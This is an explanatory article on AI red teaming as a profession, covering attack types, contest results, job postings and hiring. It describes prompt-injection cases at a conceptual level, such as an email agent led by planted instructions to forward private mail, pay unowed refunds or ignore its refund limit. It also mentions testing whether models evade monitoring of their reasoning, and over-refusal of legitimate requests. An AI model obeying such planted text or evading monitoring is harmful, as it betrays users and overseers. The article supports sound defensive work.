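# AI security jobs and the AI red-teaming profession

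## What AI red teaming and AI security work involve

AI red teaming is adversarial testing of an AI model or a product built on one. With the owner's permission, testers act as attackers or troublesome users to look for security flaws, harmful outputs or dangerous capabilities. AI security is the wider job of protecting AI models, their data and the systems around them from attackers. It does not mean using AI to defend other computer systems. Companies that develop models and companies that only use another firm's model in a product both hire people for this work.

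Official definitions of AI red teaming are broad. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as "a structured testing effort" to find flaws and vulnerabilities, including unforeseen behaviour and risks from misuse. This wording closely follows a 2023 executive order that the US government has since rescinded. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes the same order.

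### Penetration tests, red teams and fixed evaluations

A penetration tester usually takes an agreed list of systems and reports as many exploitable weaknesses as time allows. A red team starts by asking who would attack, what they want and what resources they have, then pursues that goal by the easiest route. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, call emulating adversaries in this way the defining feature of red teaming, and they think most AI red teams do too little of it. They draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about conventional computer-security red teams. The AI papers did not report agreeing terms with the system's owner beforehand or scanning the surrounding software, and none of the computer-security papers described an attack on an AI component.

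In everyday use, "AI red teaming" overlaps in meaning with related terms. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) note in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that practitioners are still working out how red teaming relates to penetration testing, evaluation and bug bounties (standing offers to pay outsiders for reports of flaws).

A benchmark gives every model the same set of inputs and scores the answers. This makes models easy to compare, but the inputs stay the same when defences change, while attackers adapt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points to defences with a reported attack success rate (the share of attempted attacks that achieve their goal) of zero that later attackers bypassed easily. *Reality Check* (2025) treats red teaming as a complement to benchmarks because testers can imitate how people really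 use a product.

Persistence matters too, because a generative model can answer the same input differently each time. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public contest to attack agents, meaning AI models that act through tools such as a browser, email or code. When the researchers replayed a selection of the winning attacks, a single query produced a policy violation in 20% to 60% of the test behaviours, depending on the model. With ten queries, the figure came close to 100% for most models. A test that tries each attack only once will therefore make a system look much safer than it is. The paper also shows that the two methods overlap, since the researchers turned 4,700 of the contest's attacks into a benchmark, which they planned to refresh through further contests.

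### What attackers go after

Attacks on AI systems fall roughly into four groups, depending on whether the attacker targets the training data, the model, the application around the model, or the underlying infrastructure.

Poisoning means tampering with what a model learns from. Around 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to train its spam filter to treat their messages as harmless. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning hard to carry out in practice because the attacker needs some control over training, but the real cases they list all involved systems that kept learning from new data after release. Some poisoned models behave normally until a specific trigger appears in the input, which makes the tampering hard to find with ordinary testing.

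An evasion attack alters a model's input without changing the model. Researchers caused an image classifier to misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. Real attackers often use simpler methods than researchers do. In one study that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. They found 100 evasion attempts, in which attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images.

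Extraction means querying a model to learn something its owner keeps secret. Researchers worked out the undisclosed size of some internal layers in commercial language models by sending them specially chosen queries. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, such as a prompt that makes a chatbot draft a scam message.

Attacks on the application exploit what the model is connected to. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it should process through the same channel, with no firm boundary between them. In direct injection, the user types the text. In indirect injection, a third party plants it in a web page, document or email that the model will read later, and the victim is often the user. For example, an email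 assistant might open a malicious message and forward private mail to the sender. Such attacks aim to cause tool misuse, in which an agent uses its legitimate access to a tool in a forbidden way. In one scenario from the 2025 contest, a user induced a medical assistant to open and disclose another patient's records.

Infrastructure attacks are the most like ordinary hacking. The main target is the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. An intruder who uses a stolen employee password to copy the weights from company storage has the whole model, and can retrain it until it no longer refuses anything. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the underlying platform to conventional security taxonomies, but anyone staffing a security team has to cover them, because an attacker will steal the weights from storage if that is easier than a more sophisticated attack.

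Weaknesses in AI models are also often harder to fix than flaws in ordinary software, where a small code change is often enough. Many have no known fix; researchers have studied evasion of image classifiers for over a decade with little progress on robustness. Sinha and colleagues therefore advise layering other protections around the model and treating each working prompt injection, for example, as one instance of a permanent class of weakness. They point out that conventional security has a few similar problems, including flaws in processors and in the protocol that routes internet traffic. As a result, much of AI security work consists of deciding what a model may access and do, on the assumption that someone will eventually fool it.

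### Three questions under one name

*The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) quotes a definition of red teaming that covers three different jobs: the search for "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats".

One goal of this work is to find out whether an attacker can break in. The tester tries to steal data or model weights, take over an agent, or make a system act against its owner. Success is usually easy to see, for example when the system issues a refund it shouldn't or sends a private file to an outsider.

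Another aim is to find out whether the model will produce harmful output, such as abuse, stereotypes, dangerous advice or confident falsehoods, even without an attacker. Microsoft, whose AI red team dates from 2018, tests for failures that ordinary users run into as well as those that malicious users provoke, and describes AI red teaming as an umbrella term for both. Someone has to judge what counts as harmful, and reasonable people will disagree about some of it.

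Capability testing examines what dangerous things a model can do at all, either on its own or for a determined misuser. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it gave the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, early access to test whether the model could replicate itself without human help. The versions the center tried were ineffective at this in preliminary tests. Evidence that the model could replicate itself would have been relevant to whether to release it and with what safeguards, even though this ability would not have been a bug in the usual sense.

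It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. If a tester jailbreaks a chatbot and gets instructions for making a poison, this shows that the chatbot's refusals can fail, but not that the instructions work or add anything to what a web search would find. Sinha and colleagues report criticism of jailbreak research for skipping this comparison with web search. A chemist could settle both points, but a specialist in network intrusion probably could not.

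Practitioners divide along these lines. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), people at firms that red-team other companies' systems described simulating adversaries to detect technical risks. Others talked mainly about harmful content, and a risk-management expert described the work as "testing in advance" to keep such content out of a system's output. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) finds no consensus on the scope of the practice or on how to assess it, and reports the worry that some of it is for show. Readers therefore learn little from a company's statement that it has red-teamed a product unless they also know what the team was testing for.

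### How the field developed

The US military coined the term "red teaming" for assigning some of its own forces to play the enemy in war games. The colour referred to the Soviet Union, the presumed enemy during the Cold War. The computer security industry then adopted the name and the method, and companies began paying teams to break into their own networks.

Academic work on attacking machine learning developed separately. In 2004 researchers showed they could construct messages that got past simple spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute inputs that mislead neural networks, the kind of model behind modern AI. When the input was an image, the changes could be too small for a person to notice. Research on such attacks then grew quickly, but for some time the field had little standing outside universities. The founder of Microsoft's AI red team, writing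 in SC Media, recalls its researchers as the "neglected middle child of computer science".

He set up that team in 2018, and Facebook had one by 2020. The Hustle's *Facebook's plan to crack down on porn* describes how users got nude pictures past the company's filter by overlaying dots or a grid, then switched to other patterns when Facebook caught on. Facebook's team looked for the patterns of failure behind such tricks. These early teams worked largely on systems that classify or recognise things. Tech Brew (2022) reports that Amanda Minnich of Microsoft took control of a partner's machine learning system by replaying a sequence of images to it in a loop.

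With generative models, red teaming expanded to cover harmful output and dangerous capabilities, and to include people from outside the companies. OpenAI has used external red teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. For GPT-4, it enlisted more than 50 experts, who, according to the Financial Times (2023), each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months. OpenAI used their findings to retrain the model before its wider launch in March 2023. Gillespie and colleagues note that most of these experts came from cybersecurity or from trust and safety, the company function that writes and enforces rules against abuse of a product. In August 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers red-teamed large language models at the hacker conference DEF CON.

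Since then attention has moved to agents. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calls indirect prompt injection a central problem for red teams that test agents, and describes a parallel shift from handwritten attacks to attacks generated by software. In a public contest in March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack agents running on 22 models, and over 62,000 succeeded. Indirect attacks worked 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%. Dziemian and colleagues describe a later public contest in which 464 participants attacked 13 models from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply also gave the user no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Because the contests had different rules, their results do not show that agents became safer.

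### A retailer's customer-service agent

Take an invented case. An online retailer buys access to a language model and builds a customer-service agent on it. The agent reads incoming email, looks up orders, replies to customers and issues refunds of up to $200 without asking anyone. It also passes photographs of damaged goods to a small image classifier that the retailer trained itself. Different specialists would look for different things:

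- A conventional security tester would check who can log in to the agent's systems, where its passwords and access keys are stored, and whether its account can open more of the customer database than it needs.
- A specialist in attacks on language models would send emails with planted instructions and see whether the agent pays a refund nobody is owed or discloses another customer's address. They would repeat each attempt many times and check whether the agent's records reveal what happened.
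- A machine learning security specialist would try doctored photographs on the damage classifier. If the retailer retrains it on past claims, they would also ask whether fraudsters could have seeded those claims.
- A trust-and-safety specialist would write as an angry customer, a child or someone in distress, and compare how the agent treats people with different names or dialects. They would also check what it says about company policy. In 2024 Air Canada was found liable for a false statement by its support chatbot.
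- An alignment specialist, who works on making models pursue what their developers and users intend, would look for trouble without any attacker. The agent might, for instance, give away refunds because satisfied customers close their tickets sooner.
- A payments-fraud expert would know what refund abuse looks like in practice, such as a run of claims for $199.

The retailer would probably not test whether the underlying model can help someone build a weapon. That is mainly the job of the model's developer, which can change the model or withhold it from release.

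The agent is risky mostly because it reads mail from strangers and can also pay out money. If a planted instruction succeeds 0.5% of the time, the lowest rate in the 2026 contest, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n emails is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, or about 63% for 200 emails and 92% for 500. The contest gave attackers more information than a stranger writing to a shop would have, so the true rate might well be lower. But email costs almost nothing to send, and the $200 limit caps the loss from each success only if the payment system enforces it. If the limit exists only in the agent's written instructions, an attacker could persuade the agent to ignore it.

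## Defining the jobs and their titles

The retailer in the example above could use six kinds of specialist, but it won't hire six people. It has to decide which tasks belong in one job, which to leave to other departments or suppliers, and what to call that job. Job postings are a good place to start if one reads the duties as well as the titles. The staffing firm CyberSN calls job titles "noisy" in its *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) and sorts postings by the work employers ask for.

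### The SANS list of roles

The SANS Institute (2026), a security training company, screened 10,643 job postings in September 2026 for a careers guide and identified ten AI security roles. Employers hire for four of them under distinct titles: AI/ML security engineer, AI red team engineer, AI governance and security risk lead, and AI security architect. Five more are existing security jobs to which employers have added AI duties. The tenth is work that no employer has yet given a title.

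SANS staff individually read an open posting from every employer they name, so the titles are in real use. They looked through 10,643 postings, but that number does not show how common any of the roles is. SANS also has a commercial interest, since it matches each role to one of its own courses and to a certificate from GIAC, its certification arm. It invites readers to find their current job and "see the role it is becoming". Anyone can check the titles against public postings, but the prediction that a given job is turning into an AI job deserves more caution because SANS earns money from people who believe it.

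The four titled roles divide roughly into designing, building, attacking and governing. CyberSecurityJobsite's *AI security jobs*, a careers page on a job board, briefly describes close equivalents of three of them. The architect designs secure infrastructure that works with the company's cloud platforms and applications. At the retailer, the architect would ask whether one agent should both read strangers' mail and pay refunds. The engineer protects AI systems throughout their life, from the training data to the software that puts a model into service. At the retailer, the engineer might move the $200 refund limit out of the agent's instructions and into the payment system. The governance lead makes sure that systems meet legal, ethical and company standards and keeps track of the risks the company has accepted. That job may involve no hands-on testing. The red team engineer attacks what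 the others have built and reports which attacks worked.

These titles may not last. ITPro's *AI is changing team structures in cybersecurity and creating new roles* covers an earlier SANS list that included an AI red team specialist, an AI supply chain security engineer and an AI incident response orchestrator. SANS had also found advertisements for an "AI Identity Deepfake Defense Specialist". Yet jobs countering deepfakes were still "on the horizon" when *AI security hiring focuses on red-teaming, SOC orchestration and governance* (Geller, 2026) reported on the autumn guide. A company that bases its staffing plan on such a list may have to rename half its posts within a year or so.

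### Six postings that share the words "red team"

Anthropic's *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) is the closest of the six to conventional security work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wants someone to attack its own products as a capable criminal would, chaining several weaknesses together to reach a goal. The posting's examples of abuse include payment fraud and coordinated manipulation of accounts. An attacker might open a batch of accounts with stolen cards and split a forbidden task among them so that no single account attracts attention. The engineer also tests agents and their tools, builds software to repeat the tests, and helps measure how well the company detects new kinds of abuse.

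Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* role is on a team that studies what AI models can do as hackers and as defenders. Hardly any of the work concerns weaknesses in Anthropic's products. Sample projects include building tools that let a model find and patch vulnerabilities by itself, running simulated networks where AI attackers compete against AI defenders, and entering models in bug bounties to compare them with human experts. The researchers also turn their results into demonstrations for policymakers.

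OpenAI's *Red Team Specialist*, a post focused on cyber risks, combines capability research with safeguard testing. The specialist examines how the company's models could help a real attacker, and whether the safeguards still work as that attacker becomes more sophisticated. OpenAI expects the specialist to tell a failed benchmark from a real danger by asking whether an attack is feasible and reliable, and what attackers could already do without the model. The tests also cover over-refusal, where a model turns down a legitimate request, such as a defender's question about malware. A smaller part of the job is testing whether outsiders can hijack agents and reviewing bug bounty reports.

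OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* mainly directs and judges tests. The specialist, an expert in biological and chemical risks, writes scenarios and success criteria, checks the quality of other people's reports, and tells the leadership how serious a finding is. The specialist also runs a "bio bounty", maintaining the challenge questions, recruiting outside researchers and doing the final risk review before OpenAI pays an award. The main product is a judgement, such as whether a model's answer would have helped someone make a pathogen.

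OpenAI's *Researcher, Automated Red Teaming* describes a job building systems that continuously look for failures. The researcher has to be good at breaking models, but mostly produces software. The first targets include classifiers, which here are separate models that screen for misuse in hacking and biology. The researcher also builds systems that try to get the most dangerous feasible biological plan out of a model, and that test whether a model can evade monitoring of its written reasoning. Colleagues use the successful attacks as training data to make the classifiers more robust.

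At the other end of the range, July AI's advertisement for an *AI Red Teamer* opens with an appeal to "writers, storytellers and creative thinkers". That appeal, which would be unlikely in an advertisement for a network penetration tester, suggests that the job involves testing what a model will say. Creativity helps with this because presenting a request as fiction is a familiar way to get around a refusal.

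"Red team" in a job title can mean attacking a product, researching a model's capabilities, judging experts' findings, building tools or testing content. An employer can avoid most of the confusion by stating which system the person will attack, what they should find out and what they will deliver. A bank that copied the Frontier Red Team posting to protect its chatbot would attract researchers who want to study autonomous hacking and would probably be disappointed by the job.

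### What the official frameworks offer

Governments publish catalogues of cybersecurity work so that employers, schools and applicants can use the same terms. The American civilian, American military and European catalogues all lack a ready-made role for an AI red teamer.

The American civilian catalogue is the NICE framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains. Its main unit is the work role, a set of tasks that someone is responsible for, together with the knowledge and skills those tasks require. A competency area is a body of knowledge and skills that many roles may need. NIST (2025) explains in a poster that tasks describe the work to be done, while knowledge and skill statements describe what a person must know or be able to do to complete it.

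NIST treats AI security as a competency area. Its *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025), released on 3 December, gave the area 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements. NIST has not added a work role for AI since. Its *Your Input Matters* lists three work roles that were open for public comment until February 2026, covering supply chain risk, general risk management and the running of learning programmes. The April release, *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026), added only the first of these.

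To define an AI security job using NICE, an employer therefore has to choose an existing work role that supplies the tasks, then add the AI knowledge and skills the job needs. NIST (2024) mentions both systems testing and research and development as work the competency area could apply to. Two companies can follow the framework and still define very different AI security jobs.

The description of the area has also become vaguer. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, reproduces the earlier wording, which covers securing AI against cyberattacks, containing it where it is used, and countering threats from AI or its users. In version 2.1.0, the area covers understanding AI systems and using them securely, to gain the benefits and limit the risks. That description fits someone who uses a chatbot carefully at work about as well as it fits a professional red-teamer. Being "competent in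 AI security" under NICE is therefore weak evidence that a person can red-team AI systems, and an employer who needs that skill should say so explicitly.

NICE statements are short and follow a fixed form. The general inventory includes "Knowledge of privacy laws and regulations" and "Skill in evaluating supplier trustworthiness". A list that CISA publishes for another part of the framework includes "Skill in developing and analyzing attack paths". All three would be useful to someone who secures AI systems, though none was written with AI in mind. NIST removed "Skill in implementing countermeasures" and "Skill in developing technical reports" because they were too broad. "Skill in AI red teaming" would also be too broad, because it could describe either a biologist or a penetration tester.

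The US Defense Department has its own framework, with 74 work roles according to DoD CIO's *Cyber Workforce Framework*. Unlike NICE, it includes work roles for AI. Slides from an April 2026 workforce summit, published by the military communications association AFCEA (2026), list five with AI in the title: AI/machine learning specialist, AI test and evaluation specialist, AI risk and ethics specialist, AI adoption specialist and AI innovation leader. None has "security" in its title. The department also approved a general red team specialist role in April 2025, but DoD's *DCWF Readiness Bulletin* places it under "cyberspace effects", a different branch of the framework from the AI roles. Someone who red-teams military AI would presumably need parts of both the test and evaluation role and the red team role.

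The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has a skills framework with a much shorter list of roles, which the trade publication ComplexDiscovery puts at 12 typical profiles. ENISA has reviewed the framework in light of AI, and ISC2 (2025), an association that certifies security professionals, reports that organisations can continue to rely on it. ISC2 adds that a company may still appoint someone to coordinate AI governance, but that this is usually a business role rather than a cybersecurity one. SANS, by contrast, counts its governance lead among the cybersecurity roles. ENISA is now revising the whole framework. Its *European Cybersecurity Skills Framework (ECSF)* lists new EU rules, emerging threats and levels of proficiency among the subjects of the revision, with a public consultation planned for the end of 2026.

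### A new occupation, or security work with a new target

People in the field disagree about whether AI security work is a new occupation. SANS Institute writes that most of the market "does not look like a new job" and resembles what analysts, incident responders and penetration testers already do. NICE's AI Security area also supports this view, because NIST drafted only 38 of its 90 statements for the purpose, and more than half describe things that security staff needed to know anyway. Employers also seem to be adding AI to existing posts on a large scale. SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026) reports that AI skills appeared in 28.5% of cybersecurity postings in the G7 countries, up from 14.2% a year earlier. But that figure covers AI skills in general, which an analyst may need for sorting alerts without ever securing a model.

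The case for calling this a new occupation is that some of its tasks had no real counterpart before. For every new model, the OpenAI specialists have to answer questions such as whether it could teach someone to write malware, which a penetration tester examining a payroll system never has to ask. Anthropic similarly wants its product red team to use the best practices of traditional security but focus on "novel abuse unique to advanced AI systems". Some of the technical knowledge is also different. To attack the retailer's damage classifier with subtly altered photographs, a tester needs some idea of how such a model learns.

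American educators have begun to act on this distinction. The National Security Agency and the National Science Foundation backed the development of two programmes of study, which NIST's *Shaping the Future of the Cyber Workforce in the Age of AI* (2026) describes as "distinct workforce pathways". Students of "Security of AI" take advanced mathematics, deep learning and adversarial learning, while those in "AI for Cybersecurity" take networking and network defence. By July 2026, ten institutions had a validated programme in AI for Cybersecurity and three had one in Security of AI, with one university counted in both. The programmes' developers are also aligning them with a National Science Foundation draft of AI work roles in cybersecurity. In NIST's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce*, Karen Wetzel, who leads work on the NICE framework, plans to add AI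 tasks to "relevant existing and new roles".

Some claims that these jobs are new are wrong. ORISE's *SANS Institute*, a resource page for students and teachers, recommends a SANS guide called *AI Cybersecurity Careers* as showing roles that "didn't exist two years ago", including the AI red team specialist, but Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. SANS's earlier careers guide, published in July 2025, has the same title and the subtitle "Emerging AI Roles with Real Impact" (Lee, 2025). In 2026, SANS shifted its message from emerging roles to mostly familiar jobs. The first message can help sell training to newcomers, and the second to people who already work in security.

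For a company that builds products on someone else's model, the evidence favours treating AI red teaming as security work with a new target. Most of what can go wrong at the retailer involves access, money and customer data, and a security team already knows how to look for ways an attacker could reach those. Companies that develop frontier models, the most capable of their time, also need people to measure dangerous capabilities, which is new work. But much of that work is closer to experimental research, or to biology, than to a single new profession.

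### A job definition for the retailer

The retailer can base the job on its own systems. It does not train language models, so the job can leave out capability research. Its one agent and one small classifier would not keep a full-time attacker busy, but it does need someone who understands both. A sensible title would be "security engineer, AI applications". The term "red team" is better left for the job description because it attracts so many different kinds of applicants.

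The retailer could base its definition on the NICE work role called Vulnerability Analysis. It is one of the smaller roles in its category, with 96 task, knowledge and skill statements according to the reference guide *NICE Framework v2.2.0 Protection & Defense (PD) Category*. The definition might read as follows.

The engineer finds ways in which outsiders could make the customer-service agent pay out money or disclose customer data, and confirms that repairs work. The tasks are to:

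- send the agent emails with planted instructions before every change of model, tools or written instructions, and record how often each attack succeeds;
- check that the payment system itself refuses any refund above $200, and that the agent's account can open only the records it needs;
- try altered photographs on the damage classifier, and look for suspicious claims in the data used to retrain it;
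- report each finding with the steps to reproduce it, its success rate and the likely loss, then test again after the repair.

The job also needs some knowledge and skills beyond the base role, written here in the NICE form. The first and third are invented for this example, and the other two are already in the framework:

- Knowledge of how language models handle instructions and data in the same input
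- Skill in developing and analyzing attack paths
- Skill in writing software that repeats attacks on an agent and scores the results
- Skill in evaluating supplier trustworthiness

The third item is there because rare failures take many tries to find. An attack that works 0.5% of the time needs about 600 independent tries for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, which is too many emails to send by hand. The last item matters because the retailer buys its model from another company and can't inspect how that company trained it.

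The definition should also list what the engineer does not do. The customer-service department judges whether the agent treats distressed or angry customers properly, and the payments team supplies the refund-fraud patterns that the engineer tries out on the agent. The model's developer tests for dangerous capabilities, though the engineer should read what it publishes about those tests before the retailer switches to a new version of the model.

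## Choosing between security, machine learning and other backgrounds

The retailer's new engineer has to trace an attack through payment software, repeat it hundreds of times, and understand why it worked on a language model. An applicant from computer security can probably trace the attack, and one from machine learning can probably do the other two tasks. An employer who can't find someone with both backgrounds has to choose one and teach the missing skills.

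### What employers ask for

For its Safeguards red team, Anthropic wants experience in penetration testing, red teaming or application security, skill with standard hacking tools, and a public record such as published vulnerabilities or bug bounty reports. Applicants must also have jailbroken models and looked for prompt injection in large agent systems. Adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on models and defences against them, is only a preferred qualification, so Anthropic apparently values experience breaking models more than knowledge of the research.

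OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* builds and tests safeguards that stop people from using OpenAI's models for hacking, yet OpenAI lists a background in cybersecurity as "nice to have". OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* role involves designing red-teaming pipelines and has no security requirement. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* role, in which engineers build autonomous AI systems to study how to defend against them, has no security requirement either.

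| Post | Security background | AI background |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Safeguards red team | Required | Jailbreaking and agent testing required; adversarial machine learning preferred |
| Anthropic, Frontier Red Team (Cyber) | "Deep expertise" | Research with language-model agents or autonomous systems |
| Anthropic, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy) | None listed | Building agents; reinforcement learning a plus |
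| OpenAI, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks | "Nice to have" | Deep learning and fine-tuning of language models |
| OpenAI, Frontier Risk Mitigations | None listed | Two years in AI safety, four in research engineering |

The background a job requires depends on the work. People who attack a finished product need to know how products break, while those who retrain a model, or build a second model to screen its users, need to know how to train one, even when the misuse is hacking. The Frontier Red Team's cyber post requires both skills, because the researcher builds AI systems that hack and judges how good they are at it.

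These five postings come from two companies and describe the people employers hope to find, who may differ from the people who do the job well. Anthropic tells applicants that not all strong candidates will meet every qualification.

### What security people know, and what they miss

Security testers start from the attacker's goal, as any red team should, but they also learn to combine small flaws. At the retailer, a tester might notice that the agent can update a customer's bank details as well as issue refunds. A thief would then only need to plant an instruction that changes the account number and wait for a genuine refund.

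Disclosure, another habit of the trade, means telling whoever can fix a flaw and agreeing with them on when to publish it. Sinha and colleagues describe a case of poor coordination. Researchers found a way to extract training data from a language model and told OpenAI, which patched the flaw, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability.

Security people have had blind spots about AI, however. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. Many security analysts assumed that the algorithms in popular machine learning toolkits were secure because large companies had published them. Only five organisations had working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six were ready to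 assign staff to the problem. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 lacked the tools to secure their systems. One analyst was more worried about targeted phishing and malware, and said that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

The study predates ChatGPT, so it is now mainly of historical interest, and the interviewers left out startups. The average company of the time was probably even less prepared than the organisations in the study, because 22 of them were in security-sensitive fields such as banking and healthcare, and ten were cybersecurity organisations.

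Some of the gap comes from the technology. A conventional vulnerability is often an isolated mistake that a tester can point to, such as a missing check on user input. When a model misbehaves, nobody may be able to explain why, and the failure may appear only in rare situations. Conventional red teams also mostly consider harm to the organisation that hired them. A chatbot that deepens a user's depression harms the user before the organisation, and a tester who thinks only about stolen data may not count this as a finding.

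Sinha and colleagues nonetheless want AI red teaming to become a branch of cyber red teaming. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* similarly criticises AI red teams for concentrating on the model and neglecting the application around it, and recommends borrowing from decades of security testing. Sinha and colleagues describe and reject the opposing view, that AI is fundamentally different from other software and that security's procedures would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Some supporters of that view want separate bug bounties and separate centres for reporting AI flaws.

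Sinha and colleagues have the better argument about products, because an attacker who wants the retailer's money does not care whether the weak point is the model or the payment system. Their argument is weaker for dangerous capabilities, where there may be no system to break into. It also concerns methods and institutions. They would accept either a security team that adds AI expertise or an AI team that adds security expertise, and they offer no evidence on which kind of person learns the other's job faster.

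### What machine learning people know, and what they miss

People trained in machine learning know how a model came to behave as it does and how further training might change it. They are also used to measuring things that vary. Suppose an attack on the retailer's agent works 6 times in 600 tries before a repair and 2 times in 600 afterwards. Even if the repair had done nothing, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. A tester used to flaws that are either present or absent might see the apparent two-thirds drop in risk and close the case too early.

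For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of prompts for attacking language models. All had a computer science background, and 15 were PhD students. Twenty saw red teaming as a search through a huge space of possible prompts and wanted to cover it efficiently. The other two saw it as detecting bad content, much like earlier research on hate speech. Only three worked on attacks that unfold over several messages. The rest tested single prompts, which would miss a fraudster who builds up a story with the retailer's agent over a week of emails.

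The researchers attribute the two views to academic training, but their figures make that doubtful. Fourteen interviewees described themselves as specialists in language models or language processing, and at least 12 of them saw the work as search. The sample is also weak evidence about company red teams, because the researchers excluded projects on security exploits when they recruited, and only three of the 16 people they invited from industry agreed to talk.

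Machine learning practitioners outside this specialty have often ignored attackers. To find out why, Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy* (2023). They recruited participants on a freelancing site without mentioning security, to avoid attracting people who already cared about it. Nearly half had never heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had ever put a defence in place. One participant said he considered computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields".

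Mink and colleagues found three barriers. First, nobody required the interviewees to learn about attacks, and their degrees, projects and company training almost never covered the subject. Only one interviewee, at a defence contractor, had colleagues who were experts in it. Second, the interviewees could not assess their own risk, because almost none had tested a model against an attacker before release and none monitored for attacks afterwards. Third, their companies had not made clear who should defend a model, and the machine learning and security teams hardly spoke to each other.

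Prompt injection has been publicized so widely since then that fewer practitioners would now be unaware of such attacks. Publicity does not remove the other two barriers. They also suggest that a company that moves a data scientist into security work has to include attacks in that person's duties, because deadlines will take priority over an interest in the subject. Several interviewees wanted to learn more once the interviewer had explained the threat, although others still regarded it as someone else's field.

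A small survey points the same way. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, asked 12 professionals about their backgrounds and their concern about attacks on models. Education and work experience in security were both associated with concern, while education and work experience in machine learning were not. The result is weak because the sample is so small. The p-value was 0.035 for education in security and 0.056 for education in machine learning, so one or two different answers could have removed the contrast. The survey also measured concern about attacks, not skill at finding them.

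### What neither group sees

Some failures are obvious only to people who know the subject or the community involved. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite research in which language models assigned less prestigious jobs and harsher criminal judgments to speakers of African American English than to speakers of standard American English. A security tester looking for intrusions would miss this difference. A machine learning researcher could easily measure it, but would first have to think of comparing dialects, which a linguist would do routinely.

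When Microsoft widened its AI red team's work to cover harmful output as well as security, it hired a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist. According to Siva Kumar (2025), in *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team*, the team's members speak 17 languages between them. Even so, Microsoft concedes in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* that many of the most serious failures require subject, language or regional knowledge that no single internal team fully has. Sinha and colleagues recommend psychologists or sociologists to test for harm to users' mental health, and chemists or virologists to test whether a model helps with weapons. Few employers need these specialists all year, and many bring them in from outside.

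Many teams do without specialists in the subject being tested. *Organization Matters* draws on interviews with 17 people in or close to red teaming in China. Their average age was 26, and more than half had done it for less than a year. Three were engineers who red-teamed alongside their main job, and one of the three covered psychological therapy. An engineer can check whether a therapy chatbot refuses to discuss suicide methods, but a clinician should judge whether its other replies would make a patient worse.

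Outside specialists also lack some relevant skills. A linguist who gets one insulting reply may not know whether the model would give it once in ten tries or once in ten thousand, and a chemist may give up when the model refuses a request that an experienced jailbreaker would rephrase.

### Who attacks language models, and why

The first people to become good at breaking chatbots had varied backgrounds. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 of them for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. They approached the most active people in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each for further names. The interviewees included a penetration tester, machine learning engineers and professors, but also an artist, a game designer and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Eight had doctorates, and two had no education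 beyond high school.

Most of the interviewees red-teamed models out of curiosity or for fun, and some also because they worried about the harm the models might do. They borrowed freely from each other's prompts. Several described the work as magic or alchemy, because they tried combinations and watched what happened without a theory of why it worked. One said it felt like "hacking at something with a machete". Inie and colleagues still identified 12 strategies and 35 techniques in what the interviewees did, so the work was more methodical than these descriptions suggest.

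The interviews are limited evidence about whom to hire, because the researchers looked for people who had published their attacks. That left out anyone who worked quietly or under contract, and formal red teams for language models barely existed at the time. Professional red-teaming also includes tedious work that a hobbyist can skip, such as sending the same attack 600 times and writing up the results. Still, the interviews show that a degree or job title is a poor way to screen for the ability to jailbreak a model.

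### Is one field easier to teach than the other?

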